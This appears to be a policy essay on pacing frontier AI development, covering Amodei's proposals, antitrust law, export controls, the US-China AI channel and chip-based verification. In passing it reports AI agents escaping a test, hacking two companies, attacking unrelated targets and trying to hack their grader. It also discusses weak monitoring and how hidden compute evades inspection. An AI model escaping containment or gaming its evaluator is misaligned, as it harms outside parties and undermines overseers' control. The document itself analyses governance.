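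The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The breach also shook Sam Altman. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

The signers asked for the means to slow down, which Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. That probably explains why so many people signed the letter, because someone who wants to stop soon and someone who doubts stopping will ever be necessary can both want the means to do so. Dean Ball, one of the signers, said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace still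 much faster than today's. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also quotes a sceptic who compared this to putting presents under the tree in December and asking the children to wait until February.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Dario Amodei turned the idea into a plan. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, recalls that in January Amodei had still thought slowing down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

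Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. His plan has three steps, which he says needn't happen strictly in order:

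1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and study how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance. Governments help where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of checking whether those governments comply.

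*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded the same day. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as another supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter. Nvidia sells chips to most of the others, so it has more to lose from a slowdown than they do. Trump and Beijing rejected the essay within days.

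These companies gave up nothing by endorsing a slower pace, because none of them had to say how fast development should go. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the remaining obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition.

#### What an evaluator inside the company adds

A company that slows down can't tell on its own whether its rivals are doing the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal AI systems can do. An evaluator with access to those systems could reassure rivals without giving them any secrets.

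Access to unpublished evidence can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR wrote in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that examples left out of the public version made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom American regulators station inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can publish criticism or leave, but can't fine the company or stop a training run. This objection is right about enforcement but matters less for reassurance, since a rival mainly needs to find out if a promise has been broken.

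Karpf also doubts Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and that Amodei's worries hadn't led him to postpone the IPO.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Any company may slow down by itself, but agreeing with competitors to do so is legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to produce less.

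Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreed slowdown gives subscribers less for their money, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies coordinated mostly on September 12, when the other chief executives responded to Amodei, but that the coordination began with the July letter.

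*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the evidence in the lawsuit is public. It includes Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. This evidence seems weak, because courts distinguish an agreement from companies independently deciding to do the same thing, and no public statement set a speed or a date. But the plaintiffs would have a much better case if the companies met and agreed on a speed or a date.

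A safety motive is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court replied that an industry can't exempt itself from competition on the grounds that competition is unsafe. AI companies that defended a joint slowdown on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

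The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. The companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted more regulation and an antitrust exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Critics of big technology companies, who rarely agree with Ferguson, shared his doubts.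 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

The suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily start discussing prices. A narrower exemption would be safer. It could cover only a maximum speed of improvement and the tests that go with it, require an official to attend every meeting, and expire after a year or two.

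Some safety cooperation between AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law can recognise genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. It probably can for sharing test methods or warnings about incidents, which, unlike an agreement to limit the speed of AI development, don't restrict what companies sell.

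If Congress sets the limit, the companies can follow it without making an agreement among themselves. They can also lobby together for such a law, because courts protect joint requests to the government even when the result would reduce competition.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei's November essay makes the case for legislation. He argued that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that broke ranks could endanger everyone, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

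1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, without waiting for the public release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Tests would be compulsory, and the government could block dangerous models. Amodei wants a set procedure for blocking them, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The export order that took Anthropic's own models off the market in June is an obvious example of what he wants to avoid.
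3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing.** A company couldn't train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Huamani and Chan that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. Airlines compete on price, but they all answer to the same safety regulator, so none can undercut the others by skipping inspections. Amodei's law would aim for something similar.

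#### Ways around a speed limit

A speed limit needs a definition of "significantly more capable". Suppose the law requires a wait whenever a model is at least 20% better than the one before it. A company could then double its model's ability without waiting by making five improvements of 15% each (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). Lawmakers could close this gap by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

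It also needs a way to measure capability. Parekh notes that Amodei credits OpenAI with a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next words. Lower scores are better, and developers can't easily fake them on text that a tester keeps secret. But later stages of training can make a model much better at coding or hacking without lowering its perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would miss those improvements.

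#### Which state laws would survive?

Amodei thinks a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also opposes letting companies use compliance with the law to escape lawsuits (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in the autumn left the states less room to regulate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei may have changed his mind or been preparing to bargain. Either way, the bill Anthropic eventually supports in Congress will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

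Trump could veto any such law. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects him to veto anything Congress passes. Stanton also quotes Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may now work with Democrats.

#### What Anthropic already does

Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during those two weeks, so the rule both slows capability research and gives safety research a short head start on each new model.

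The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Parekh. It keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computers, and it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. Better security makes a slowdown more useful, because anyone who stole the model during the delay would cancel out the benefit.

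Amodei calls these steps experiments and says the wait may get longer. The Straits Times pointed out that 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 he wants the law to require, and saw this as a sign of pressure from investors. Häggström is harsher. He assumes that AI might need six more generations to become truly dangerous once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months if each wait lasted 60 to 90 days. In his comparison with driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, he now thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

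The criticism that the wait is too short is fair. But a single company would struggle to keep up a much longer wait while OpenAI used its newest models for research from the first day, which is why Amodei wants a law.

### Buying time with export controls

A country with a bigger lead can develop AI more slowly and safely without falling behind. If the American lead grew from six months to nine, Congress could adopt rules that delay development by three months and still leave the country six months ahead.

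Amodei calls this "the best of both worlds". Besides blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment, he wants to stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres, protect model weights and research secrets from theft, and crack down on distillation. Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports:

- The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress stop sales of advanced chips to China.
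- The MATCH Act would press allies to match American limits on chip-making equipment.

Chip exports affect the lead over China far more than disclosure and testing rules do, so politicians who support export controls have less reason to oppose those rules because of China. But the controls don't require companies to spend the extra months on safety. They could keep racing with a bigger lead, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's critics feared would happen under his plan. Congress could prevent this by putting the controls and the waiting period in the same bill.

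#### Would controls make an agreement less likely?

The main objection to export controls is that they convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep China down and that safety talks are part of that plan. The Decoder called Amodei's June proposal for an alliance of democracies behind export controls "Cold War logic in AI clothing". In the racing model, a bigger lead doesn't improve safety if Chinese enmity, which nobody knows how to measure, grows in proportion.

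Supporters of controls can point out that China agreed to an AI dialogue in September 2026 even though the United States has limited chip sales to it since 2022. But talks require very little of China, whereas a slowdown would require it to accept second place for longer. China has more reason to refuse that if the controls are what put it in second place.

Amodei wants to coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls". This rules out the most valuable thing the United States could offer in return for inspections, which is more chips. But if China bought the chips and then broke the agreement, the United States couldn't get them back. Selling the chips in stages, with each shipment depending on another round of inspections, would limit the loss.

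### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026 and again in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House announced on September 25 that the two countries had established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed all this a day later, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported.

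The two statements are nearly identical, apart from the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese statement calls it AI throughout. The difference is trivial, but it shows how two governments can leave the same meeting with different accounts of what they agreed.

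The hotline would help if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. This would look like an American attack to the Chinese engineers, and Beijing might retaliate. Washington could use the hotline to admit the accident, identify the model and explain how to stop it. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

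A channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two countries also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), which may matter as much as the AI channel. The company at fault would also have to tell its own government quickly. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, which would be far too slow in a crisis.

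The hotline makes accidental war less likely but doesn't slow AI development. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". It reported that Trump dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said AI must develop under human control.

Wider agreements have achieved less. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, but the United States and China did not. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent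 oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further, arguing that if the dangers are as large as Amodei says, a group of democracies can't manage them alone. It proposes a UN process on verification that would lead to a body able to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would fill a gap, but neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to give it power over its own best models.

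### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has proposed a more modest approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". Under it, each country would make its own AI safer without a treaty or waiting for the other.

Sheehan's approach can work because many precautions are worthwhile whatever the rival does. A Chinese model that escaped its developer's control would probably do damage in China first, and a model that helps terrorists endangers the country that built it. The recent release policies and outside tests at DeepSeek and Tencent are the kind of progress the approach relies on, and no agreement with Washington required them.

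Even without much trust, the United States and China could exchange test methods, descriptions of incidents and techniques for keeping models under control. The United States did something similar in the 1960s, when officials deliberately let the Soviet Union learn about the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks didn't make Soviet missiles more powerful, and Americans were safer if both sides had them. Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI, since a method for making a model follow instructions also makes it more useful.

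Parallel safety stops working when a precaution takes a lot of time. Each country then has a reason to wait for the other to go first, and its officials can't rule out that the other is secretly skipping the slow parts. A verified slowdown is meant for those precautions. It could support longer delays or even a pause, but only if both governments agree to it and can detect cheating.

| | Safety in parallel | Verified mutual slowdown |
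|---|---|---|
| Agreement needed | None | A detailed one |
| Suitable precautions | Tests, safeguards, incident reports | Long waits, limits on training, a pause |
| If the other side cheats | Little changes | The honest side loses part of its lead or falls further behind |
| Could begin | Already has | After months or years of negotiation |

The two approaches don't conflict. Governments that have compared test results for a year would find it easier to negotiate about inspections.

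### What inspectors would check

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, and very few companies make them. Most verification proposals therefore start with hardware because inspectors can count it, whereas anyone can copy software.

Under a treaty, each country would declare how many advanced chips it had and where they were, and inspectors could compare the totals with manufacturers' records. Timing a chip's replies to servers in known places could also help inspectors check its location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Chip Security Act could bring this kind of technology into use as an export control, and negotiators could later use the technology to verify a treaty. The location checks wouldn't cover Huawei's chips unless Beijing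 agreed.

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need their own power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The table shows how much electricity a secret site would need and how long it would take to do 10²⁶ calculations, the amount of training at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. The estimates are for Nvidia H100 chips that run at 40% of their top speed and use 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

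| Hidden chips | Electricity | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1 month |

A thousand chips could sit unnoticed in an ordinary building, but they would be too slow to matter for a large training run. A hundred thousand would use as much electricity as a small city. Sites of the size in the middle row are the worrying ones, particularly if a government linked several of them.

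**Training runs.** Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer keeps a record of the whole run, and inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether they get the same snapshots. A developer that had secretly trained a larger model couldn't easily produce a matching record.

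Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's declared chips, checking 300 would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it used only 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

Both countries would worry that inspectors were spies. Nuclear treaties faced the same problem. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted each other's warheads with covers over them to hide the design. Chips could similarly produce a coded summary of their work that proves a run stayed within the limit without revealing the model. Engineers would still have to prevent a government with physical control of the chips from tampering with the system.

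### What inspectors could miss

Random checks work only on chips that a country has declared. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, so the United States couldn't tell whether a Chinese declaration was complete. China would have similar doubts about whether the United States had declared the chips at its secret military sites.

Better algorithms leave no trace, since a discovery can fit in an email. If researchers learn to train the same model with half the compute, a limit on compute allows twice as much progress as the negotiators intended. A treaty would have to lower its limits regularly to keep up.

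The hardest thing to detect is AI doing AI research. A company that has finished a powerful model can use it to work on the next one without a new training run. From outside, a data centre where the model is designing its successor looks much like one where it is answering customers' questions. Inspectors could tell the difference only by reading what the model was working on, which would include the company's most valuable secrets. An embedded evaluator could do that inside an American company, but neither government is likely to give the other's evaluators the same access. A cap on very large training runs would therefore be much easier to enforce by treaty than Amodei's waiting period.
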